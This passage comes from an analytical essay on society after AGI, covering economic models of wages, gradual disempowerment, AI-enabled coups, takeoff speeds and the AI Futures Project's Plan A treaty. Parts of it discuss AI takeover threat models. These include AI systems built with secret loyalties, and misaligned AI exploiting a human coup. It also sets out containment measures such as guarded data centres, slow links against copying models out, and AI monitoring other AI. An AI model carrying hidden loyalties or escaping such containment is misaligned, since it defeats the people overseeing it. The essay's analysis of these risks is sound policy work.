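| Total revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 60% | 10% |

The government can easily afford to help. Workers' income after tax has fallen from 42 to 21, so a payment of 21 would restore it and leave the government with 69, more than twice its original budget. But the government now has less to lose by refusing. If workers stopped earning and paying tax, it would directly lose a tenth of its revenue, compared with three-fifths before.

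Under a flat tax, workers' share of revenue equals their share of income, however large the economy is. Faster growth therefore makes a government more able to be generous without giving it more reason to be. The example leaves out every other reason for generosity, such as wanting to win the next election, and assumes a very large fall in labour's share of income.

### What votes and shares could change

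Oil-rich countries have used their revenue in very different ways. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat will protect people after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

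Norway is a more encouraging case. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy, capable officials and little corruption when it found oil, and its public oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. If AI income works like oil income, its effect on a country will depend heavily on the institutions in place when the money arrives. If AGI comes soon, those will be roughly the institutions the country has today.

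*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, similarly concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper is less careful with its evidence. It claims that most people in several oil states, including Oman, live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Votes give people some power that does not depend on their wages. In the invented example, a majority that can still remove the government can demand the payment of 21. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, lists other measures that voters could choose: banning AI from critical sectors, letting AI-run companies grow only as they build a record of being trustworthy, and directing support to people who have lost their jobs to AI.

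Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but would matter less. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. This would weaken voters, though they would keep some power if rival parties used AI systems controlled by different companies. The danger is greater if everyone gets advice from the same few systems, or if the government can use AI to shape what voters believe.

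Owning capital would help people in a different way. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why the shift from labour to capital increases inequality by default. Each person has one brain and cannot accumulate more, so the ability to work is spread widely. Ownership of capital is far more concentrated, and ownership of AI services even more so. Spreading it is possible, but the amount required is large. In the example, if ordinary people owned a fraction $q$ of all capital, their share of tax revenue would be

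$$0.10 + 0.90\,q$$

To provide 60 per cent of revenue again, they would have to own about 56 per cent of the country's capital.

Even broad share ownership would not give people back the leverage they had as workers. Workers can stop a factory by striking, but it keeps running when unhappy shareholders sell their shares. Shareholders' income also depends on courts and governments continuing to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical warning from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The warning applies to power more than to income. Someone whose shares grow more slowly than a billionaire's could still live well, which is a good reason to spread ownership even if it doesn't preserve democracy.

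### When a few people seize power on purpose

Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, describes a more familiar threat, in which a small group deliberately uses AI to seize control of a country. A head of state or the leaders of an AI company might lead the group. They might make AI systems obey only them, build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or keep the most capable models to themselves.

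A coup today requires many people to cooperate. A general can order troops to surround parliament, but officers may refuse and civil servants may stay home. AI soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle quickly, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that stops needing people over years. The two threats call for different safeguards. Inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties makes it harder for a president to seize power with an automated army, and a basic income helps workers who lose their jobs, but neither can replace the other.

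Gradual change could still make a coup easier. A government that has replaced most of its soldiers with AI to save money has also removed people who might have refused an illegal order. Drago and Laine think the overall effect on coups is uncertain, because fewer people would have to cooperate, but software permissions could restrict an AI army more tightly than custom restricts a human one. That protection depends on a sound process for changing the permissions.

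A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggested that a successful human coup would be evidence that alignment worked, since the AI systems had handed power over to the person who asked for it. But the participant thought anyone attempting such a coup would probably also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control.

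### Near or distant AGI, slow or fast takeoff

The likelihood of each of these threats depends on when AGI arrives and how fast the takeoff is. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord described a fast takeoff as one that takes months, weeks or days, and a slow takeoff as one that takes years or decades. Combining these two speeds with near and distant dates for AGI gives four cases.

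| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Near AGI** | Favours structural models. Today's institutions meet the change almost unreformed, and people can lose influence over several years. | Favours an AI takeover or a coup. There may be no time for gradual loss of influence to matter. |
| **Distant AGI** | People could lose influence over a longer period, but governments also have longer to reform. | Favours an AI takeover or a coup, though safety researchers have had more time. Weaker AI may already have damaged institutions. |

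The table only partly supports the idea that short timelines favoured structural threat models in 2025. Someone who changes their forecast of AGI from 2060 to 2030 moves from the bottom row to the top one, which also includes takeovers and coups. A nearer date leaves less time both to reform the tax system and to solve alignment. It therefore raises the risk from both kinds of threat, and it favours structural threat models only if the takeoff is slow.

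If AGI is nearer, a slow takeoff might be more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an online post from before 2025, argues this, as did Altman when he wrote about unused computing power. The post also claims that an extra year during the takeoff is worth more than an extra year before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to agree, which is that researchers can aim their safety work much better when they can see what form AI is taking. The same is true of economic policy, since a finance ministry could study real unemployment figures instead of guessing.

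But some reasons for expecting AGI soon are also reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Many people with very short timelines expect AI to speed up AI research, as it does in *AI 2027*. If AI doubles the pace of research before AGI arrives, it will probably increase the pace further afterwards. The two arguments support opposite conclusions, and nobody has good evidence about which is stronger. So knowing only that timelines are short doesn't help much in predicting which column of the table to expect.

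Calling an AI takeoff "slow" can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. People in AI safety had called this kind of takeoff slow because it has no sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten compares it to Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down.

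If the takeoff from AI that can do a fifth of jobs to AI that can do all of them took three years, it would be shorter than the term of many parliaments. A five-year reform that had to be ready by the end would need to start two years before the takeoff began, when voters would have seen little unemployment. If the takeoff lasted fifteen years, the same reform could start ten years into it, although workers might have lost much of their leverage by then. Structural threat models are therefore most worrying when the change takes long enough to displace people but leaves too little time for political reform.

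Structural threat models depend on how fast employers and governments adopt AI, which may be much slower than progress in the laboratories. Suppose AI becomes superhuman in a month, stays under its owners' control, and then takes twenty years to spread through offices and ministries, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption would suggest. People could then lose influence gradually despite the fast takeoff. An AI takeover or a coup might still come first, but otherwise a structural threat would have time to develop.

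Of the two structural works, Drago and Laine's belongs in the top left cell of the table. They expect AGI soon, but with a slower takeoff than in *AI 2027*, because robots and training data will limit the pace. They expect several companies and countries to compete as a result, which would keep up the pressure to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. They argue that people could lose influence through many small improvements in AI, without any single breakthrough. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could accept their whole argument and worry about the decades before it, though the problem is more urgent if AGI is near.

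### Whether people would let it happen

Both works describe a society that loses its influence with little resistance. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this implausible. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people also resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI in film and television.

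Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be better organised than the Luddites, because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. These differences make a single, worldwide loss of influence less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

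His examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had a stronger position because the studios still needed them. None of his historical cases provides the harder test of resistance by people whom employers no longer need. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

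*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people might react constantly to crises and still lose influence. In its account, governments tend to deal with visible crises and neglect slow problems, and AI systems that compete for attention make this worse by promoting whatever provokes the most outrage. Each crisis takes money and skilled staff from long-term work. A ministry might, for example, pay emergency grants after every factory closure but never find the staff to design a lasting system of income support. Eventually the government can no longer do the long-term work itself and hands more of it to AI. The AI systems then keep applying the values of the time when people set them up, and nobody has the expertise to change them.

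Sahoo simulated this process and found that human institutions passed the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures come from a single-author workshop paper whose model includes a threshold below which governments can hardly rebuild their abilities, and they are not evidence of how long real institutions would last. But they illustrate how much a structural threat can depend on having time to develop. In Davidson's forecast, superhuman AI would have existed for over a decade before Sahoo's simulated institutions passed that point.

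Sahoo proposes remedies that deliberately accept some waste, such as constitutionally protected prevention budgets that can't be diverted during a crisis. Central banks are a partial precedent, since governments have chosen to give up day-to-day control of interest rates. This suggests that a society can protect long-term work from short-term pressure if it decides to early enough.

Kulveit and colleagues discussed resistance more than Jedlička acknowledges, and their discussion is the best reply to him. They expect people and firms that resist to lose out to those that do not. A country that keeps human officials and limits AI may become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the most powerful countries could be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement to last. Protest also becomes harder as governments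 use AI to predict and prevent it.

This reply is persuasive for armies and for companies that compete internationally. It is weaker for schools, courts and elected offices, where voters could insist on people rather than AI and accept the disadvantages. A country that limited AI there could fall somewhat behind its rivals without collapsing, as many countries with expensive welfare states do today. Jedlička's point that countries will differ does not settle whether stronger countries would leave it alone.

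The reply also depends on when people resist. A strike by office workers would be expensive for employers while AI can do a fifth of their jobs, but almost harmless once AI can do all of them. Jedlička argues that people may act on the expectation of AGI before it exists, and he calls a reaction large enough to redirect AI a "social singularity". If he is right, a forecast of AGI within five years would be much more likely than a forecast of AGI in 2060 to provoke resistance while workers still have leverage.

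## The research posts, workshops and plans that followed

The organised work on post-AGI society that began in 2025 came mostly from researchers and economists. Google DeepMind advertised a research post, academics held workshops, an economist worked out how AGI would affect wages, and the AI Futures Project wrote a plan for the years up to 2040. The plan involved much more work than some of the other efforts, taking up most of a small team's time for a year. The advertisement shows that Google DeepMind was willing to pay a salary.

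### Google DeepMind's posts

In April 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for one scientist to work on topics including AGI's effects on society, machine consciousness and the path from AGI to superintelligence. The scientist would also build "infrastructure and evaluation frameworks" for measuring AI's effects on society, according to 404 Media. This is probably the most practical part of the job, because someone could start measuring how AI changes a law firm's work straight away, while researchers don't agree on what would show that a machine is conscious.

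The company's 2026 listings divided the subject between social science and technical forecasting. This is sensible because someone who can model how quickly AI will improve may know little about courts or pensions. But AI's effect on pensions depends partly on how quickly it improves, so each group will need the other's results.

The organisers of the December 2025 workshop listed three Google DeepMind researchers, Iason Gabriel, Michiel Bakker and Wil Cunningham, among their planned speakers. This is a slightly better sign of work in progress than job listings, which contain no findings.

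### Three workshops

The first post-AGI workshop was held in Vancouver in July 2025 and the second in San Diego that December, with a third planned for Berkeley in May 2026. David Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists the thirteen talks on the Vancouver programme.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete. His test case was a group he called "Locusts", who want to use all available resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Anyone who spends resources on something else, such as art or caring for the elderly, has less left for growth.

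A small difference in growth rates can produce a large difference in size. If, for example, the Locusts reinvested everything and grew by 10 per cent a year, while a kinder society that started at the same size grew by 8 per cent, the Locusts would be about six times as large after a century. The kinder society's share of the total would have fallen from half to about 14 per cent, but the society would also have grown about 2,200-fold, so its members could be extremely comfortable. Whether they had lost anything important would depend on whether the Locusts could take what they owned. Carlsmith's question therefore leads back to property rights, and to who would enforce them against a much stronger neighbour.

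Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, assumed that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, and proposed aiming for healthy relations between unequals, like those between parent and child. The comparison is attractive but optimistic. Most parents love their children before the children can do anything for them, and most children grow up, whereas people after AGI might always be the weaker side, and nobody yet knows how to make the stronger side care about them.

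Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell disagreed about whether competing states must neglect their citizens' welfare, and Patell's counterexample had only two states. The number plausibly matters because two states can watch and respond to each other, whereas a state among many can always lose ground to a rival it wasn't watching. The two-state case is somewhat relevant if the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. But an equilibrium is only a situation in which neither side can gain by changing course on its own. Its existence doesn't show that the two countries would reach it, and the same game may have worse equilibria.

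A few speakers proposed things that people could do now. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested flooding the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them. This is at least plausible, because the persona of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot spread through training data in much the same way. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the wealth from AI, spoke about predicting where that wealth would accumulate and what evidence would show it happening. Governments could act on such evidence without having to predict when AGI would arrive.

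Duvenaud wrote that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", and worried that a workshop full of experts would make outsiders think somebody was calmly handling the problem. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even if they were implausible. He thought experts speculate too little about life after AGI, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish.

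The planned speakers for San Diego included more people from AI companies and, tentatively, the economist Anton Korinek. This broadened the discussion but still didn't provide a plan. The fullest answers to Duvenaud's complaint came from outside the workshops, first in economic theory and then in a detailed scenario.

### What AGI would do to wages

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) wrote *We Won't be Missed* as a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI. The chapter cites *AI 2027* and *The Intelligence Curse* as examples of a growing literature of "world-building exercises". The citation is brief and his model does not depend on either work, but it shows that the scenarios had reached academic economics within about six months of publication.

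Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to make computers do all the work that people do, given enough computing power. A job can therefore be possible to automate but not worth automating. For example, an AI therapist might be as good as the best human one but need so much computing power that people keep doing the work.

Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and academic economics.

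AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people ran power stations, electricity would become ever scarcer as compute grew and AI produced more of everything else, and eventually it would be worth using some of that compute to run power stations too. This weakens an old argument for human jobs based on the theory of comparative advantage, which says that a weaker trading partner should specialise in what it does relatively well. The supply of human work is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so an economy that left any bottleneck entirely to people would stop growing in a balanced way.

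People can still work after that, and their wages don't fall to zero. A worker saves the compute that an AI system would have needed to do the same job. In the basic version of the model, the wage for work that AI also does is

$$W = A \cdot c$$

Here $c$ is the compute needed to replace the worker at the most demanding task they can do, and $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute would produce elsewhere. If replacing a tax adviser for a year takes compute that could otherwise produce $40,000 of goods, the adviser earns $40,000. Someone doing supplementary work that has not been automated earns less than the value of what the compute needed to replace them could produce elsewhere, since otherwise a firm would automate that work too.

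Wages are then tied to the cost of compute while total output grows with the amount of it. Labour's share of income cannot be larger than

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where $H$ is the compute needed to replace everyone's work and $Q$ is the compute that exists. As $Q$ grows without limit, the share falls towards zero.

The formula gives little indication of how soon labour's share would fall. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second and uses $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ for one person. With eight billion people, compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the upper limit on labour's share fell to half. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for running AI models, this would take between 10 and 17 years. The calculation is crude, because nobody knows how much compute a job needs. Still, AGI could arrive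 well before labour's share collapsed, giving governments some time to act while most income still came from work.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If their work in the AGI economy were worth less than that, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved.

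The argument covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose badly. It also assumes that work and compute are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would have to bid against AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo accepts this and replies that AGI should help to expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he writes, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That offers less reassurance to people who own no land. Restrepo's proof does not rule out the severe outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for necessities.

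### Smooth and jagged transitions

How people fare during the transition depends on what holds automation back. If there isn't enough compute, firms automate tasks gradually, wages move smoothly, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't ready, each breakthrough changes jobs immediately. For example, if a court interpreter's last remaining task is one that AI cannot yet do, the interpreter's pay may rise sharply because the skill has become scarce, then drop overnight to the cost of the equivalent compute. For Restrepo, a central policy question is how to help workers share this kind of risk.

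In an extended version of the model, AI also does scientific research. Output then grows at the rate

$$g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 40 per cent a year and $\beta$ is 2, output grows by 60 per cent. The same equations imply that wages rise with technology, by 20 per cent a year in this example. Workers would be getting richer very quickly while their share of income shrank.

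Restrepo finds no explosion in growth, but he assumes that compute grows at a steady rate regardless of the economy. If AI could build chip factories and power stations, faster economic growth would produce more compute, which would speed up growth further. MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably dispute the chapter's assumption about compute first.

He briefly suggests two ways to share the income, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. He doesn't examine whether a government would keep doing either once few people were needed, the question Drago and Laine raised. The chapter's title refers to a different loss, that of being needed. He writes that "we would not be missed" after AGI, whereas the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today.

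### Economic work inside the laboratories

AI companies also started to support economic research. Restrepo discloses that he joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025, five months before the date on his chapter. Anthropic has also published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which compares its own scenarios with earlier estimates. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, or about 7 per cent of extra growth a year over four years. One earlier estimate it cites adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 6 per cent over the same period.

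For the extreme scenario at the top of its range, Anthropic had to use different comparisons, including Tom Davidson's takeoff model, work by Korinek, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that most economists would once have ignored.

Such scenarios could help a finance ministry test a budget. But publishing scenarios or appointing advisers doesn't commit a company to anything. The basic income experiment that Altman sponsored years earlier was a more concrete step, because it paid people. An AI company also has an interest in the conclusions, since large gains attract investors and may later lead to taxes. The economic work is useful mainly as analysis that other people can check, and Restrepo's chapter is easier to check than most because it sets out its assumptions and derivations.

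### A plan from the team behind AI 2027

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Daniel Kokotajlo and three of his co-writers on *AI 2027* wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Scott Alexander did some of the writing but was not listed as an author.

*AI 2027* described what its writers expected to happen, whereas the new scenario, Plan A, describes what they think governments should do. The AI Futures Project recommends only the plan's adoption and presents its effects as predictions. Critics can therefore accept the aim but dispute whether the plan would achieve it.

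The story begins with an American presidential election in 2028 in which AI is the main issue. The main dates and figures are these:

| Date | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| 2030 | AI would have fully automated AI research without the deal |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year |
| 2033 | A citizens' dividend begins at $25,000 a person |
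| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million a person |
| Mid-2030s | Countries pause at AI that outperforms top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | AI systems begin to develop superintelligence |

Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the table supports this. The plan slows AI by about a decade compared with the team's default forecast, but economic growth in the early 2030s would still be faster than any large economy has ever experienced.

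### Chips, open research and a ceiling

The deal begins with chips because they are easier to count than software. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly monitor the factories, use sales records to find existing chips, and move those chips to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect. The team estimates that these steps would account for 98.5 per cent of the chips.

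Each country would have to assume that the other was hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. It puts the chance that the secret project succeeds in this scenario below 10 per cent, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow America even if the secret project failed. This is a good objection, though it applies less if the agreement also gives China most of what it wants.

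The next part of the deal is what the team calls total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens on their research computers, but keep customers' conversations private. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo supports this partly for safety, because outsiders could see whether a company was taking risks, and partly because of concerns about power, because the public could see what values a company was putting into its AI systems. This is one of the few proposals that would help against both hidden loyalties and ordinary accidents.

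The team would not require companies to publish finished models. A finished model is easier to misuse, because removing its safeguards takes much less compute than training a new one from published methods. The team also argued that training code and data are easier to inspect than the resulting model. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reader replied that many of the best inspection methods need the model itself. A team member then acknowledged that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AI systems could fully audit. This would limit the plan's "total" transparency, since citizens could not check all the data themselves. The team has a weaker version of the transparency proposal in reserve and says the rest of the plan doesn't depend on the stronger one.

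Open research would also discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since they would have to share whatever they found. The team wants this effect because a country can shut down a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

The third part is a limit on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at a level that allows AI better than the top human experts. The plan doesn't assume that this AI is aligned. It would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor it. The two countries would then put billions of the guarded systems to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

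Under the plan, by around 2040, if people were confident of the results, they would give aligned AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected governments kept control of policy. An AI system could then refuse a president who tried to launch missiles during a coup. This would be an enormous constitutional change, and some friendly critics, including Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, wanted a slower handover.

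### A dividend for people without jobs

Under Plan A, AI takes over most office work soon after it reaches the level of top experts, and robots spread into the rest of the economy. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting the compute in use and letting countries trade their allowances. They also confine the fastest industrial growth to heavily monitored zones, partly to stop one country from becoming so much richer that it could crush the other. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America would gain about a ninefold advantage in ten years.

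The citizens' dividend replaces wages and rises with the production of compute, so everyone has a direct claim on the resource that generates most of the income. This is close to Restrepo's suggestion to share the returns on compute as if it were public land.

The amounts are hard to interpret. The dividend rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years, a 64-fold increase. If the cap on growth applied throughout, output could rise only fourfold in that time, so the dividend's share of output would have to rise sixteenfold. Alexander notes that all the figures adjust for extreme falls in prices, which may explain much of the difference. The figures show that the team expects great abundance, but readers can't work out from them what kind of flat the money would rent.

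People outside the 8 per cent in work might still be able to find jobs. In Restrepo's model, people can always earn the value of the compute their work saves, but someone with a dividend of $1.6 million may choose not to work. More importantly, in both accounts almost all income would come from owning compute or from a political decision to share it.

Alexander himself asks what would make politicians share it. Under the plan, voters and officials would consult trustworthy AI forecasters, who could show convincingly that a generous policy would work and that the alternative was mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners. This answer is weak because the people who might end the dividend could understand the forecast and still prefer the alternative, if they expected to be among the few owners. Competition between companies and open research would make it harder for any one group to reach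 that position, and are probably better protection than the forecasters.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know what life would feel like. He expects people to have more than enough material goods, and he expects old political factions and ideologies to break up. People would still think at their usual speed, while their AI advisers would think a hundred times faster.

### Testing a policy by writing out its success

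The team chose a story because it distrusts policy papers. It tests a policy by writing a detailed and plausible account of the world in which that policy succeeds, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. If the writer cannot get from the policy to the good result without an implausible step, the policy has a problem that a list of its merits would not reveal.

A simple pause on AI shows how the test works. Suppose that two countries stop developing more capable AI but keep making chips, and relations break down after five years. Both now have far more compute than when they stopped, so the race restarts much faster and leaves even less time for safety work. Anyone who tried to write the sixth year would notice this problem, which someone who only argued for "a pause" might never see.

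Plan A's response is to make progress reversible. Each country would put the data centres it builds under the deal where the other could reach them. Chinese data centres would go to Canada, for example, and American ones to Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy these data centres. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

The team reports that it often wrote up an idea it liked and then found that it contradicted another part of the plan. Writing a scenario exposes such contradictions better than a list of recommendations does. But this test is limited when the people who propose a policy also write the story, because a scenario can be consistent throughout and still be very unlikely.

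Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan came from people who don't expect superintelligence soon, and who should therefore oppose large sacrifices to delay it. Séb Krier, a policy researcher and critic of the plan, doubts that the economy could grow by 50 per cent in 2032, because robots would take longer to become reliable, legal and useful to firms. On that view, people would have most of the extra decade the plan seeks even without a treaty.

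### Why the two countries would sign

Plan A needs the world's two most powerful countries to trust inspections of their most valuable technology within about three years. Alexander acknowledges that the writers chose to make America wise in the story. They held the other countries to a stricter standard, having each act in its own interest and try to cheat when it can.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this assumes away the hardest part. China might accept a deal that gave it American research and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington would be least likely to offer. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Monitoring equipment can show whether a country has broken a promise, but it can't create terms both countries would accept or make a later president keep them.

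He also thinks the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths, with America directing private industry as China does and China as open to auditors as America. The plan would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts, private owners and Taiwan, where much of the chip industry is. The exposed data centres might make matters worse, because a country that feared losing them in a crisis would have a reason to strike first.

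The team answers that the present race is terrible for China because it is behind, its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and an enforced tie would be better for them than defeat. The team expects Beijing to realize this as AI becomes more capable. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project.

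This explains China's interest better than America's. A president who believed the United States would win might see little reason to accept a tie. The team replies that even the winner would face dangers at home. It might lose control of its own AI, or a few Americans might use the AI to end American democracy, and neither danger has a close parallel with nuclear weapons. This argument is strong only for a president who shares those fears. The wartime alliance is also an awkward precedent, since the two countries had a common enemy and stopped cooperating soon after beating it.

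The team does not claim that the plan is likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent, while Friedman gives their individual estimates as 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman also reports that they see a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2 to 10 per cent chance that the countries adopt such a deal and that it holds for a decade. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they adopt it.

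A plan that is unlikely to happen may still be worth pursuing if every alternative is worse. The team compares itself with the planners of the Normandy landings, who knew that events would depart from their plan and still needed one. Greenblatt offers a more convincing defence, writing that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that partial versions would also help. Open research in one country and equipment that can verify what a data centre is doing would both be useful without a treaty. The team expects such equipment to cost only a few billion dollars at first, and to add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, much of the work on it has not started or is behind schedule.

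Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards a smaller first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. His early measures include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use most of their compute to serve customers, with perhaps 20 per cent for research. Friedman wants to begin with narrow promises, limited inspections and emergency hotlines, with Plan A as a distant possibility. They still disagree about how much time there is, which matters because a gradual approach that would be sensible with twenty years could be much too slow with three.

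## Whether shorter forecasts caused the attention

If shorter AGI forecasts caused the new interest in society after AGI, the forecasts should have shortened before the interest began, and people who worked on the subject should mention timelines when they explain why they did it. Interest should also weaken when forecasts lengthen, and people who hear a near date for AGI should become more concerned than people who hear a distant one.

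The order of events fits the idea that shorter forecasts caused the attention, and so do some of the reasons people gave. Forecasts lengthened in late 2025, but too little to test this idea well. In an experiment that varied the forecast date, hearing a nearer date did not generally make people more worried about their jobs or more willing to support new policies.

### The order of events

Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, too late to have prompted the earliest work. Kulveit and colleagues had published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper had followed in March. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a post-AGI scientist closed on 25 April, and a company of that size is unlikely to have created a research post in response to the scenario within three weeks.

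Earlier forecasts could have prompted all of this work. Most of the shortening on Metaculus and in the surveys of AI researchers had probably happened by the end of 2023. Someone who changed their mind in 2023, then spent a year or more finding co-authors and writing, would have published around the start of 2025. What Altman and Amodei wrote in January and February 2025 is a less likely cause of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Kulveit and colleagues must have done most of the work by then. But it came early enough to affect the scenario *AI 2027*, which opens with predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years, and then describes what that might look like.

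Some of the work came before forecasts shortened. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote about worker-replacing AI in 2018, and Christiano and Critch published their structural threat models in 2019 and 2021, when surveyed researchers still expected AGI around 2060. This work had few followers at the time, so shorter forecasts may have done more to attract an audience for these ideas than to inspire them.

Deger Turan directly connects the forecasts with the new work. He runs Metaculus, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and was listed on the draft programme of the December 2025 workshop with a talk about slow loss of control. He therefore knew the forecasts very well, though that doesn't show that they influenced what he chose to write about.

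### The reasons people gave

Drago and Laine rely on dates most openly. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they cite the company leaders' forecasts and METR's trend to support their premise that AGI could be only a few years away. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that people should prepare now also relies on an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date, and neither do the workshops that grew out of the same circle. The call for the December workshop assumes only that controllable AI will eventually transform the world, which could happen in 2030 or 2090. The announcement of the first workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, assumes a world in which AI has already surpassed human abilities. One of its questions, close to Carlsmith's, is whether uncompetitive values can survive, which a philosopher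 could have asked in 1990.

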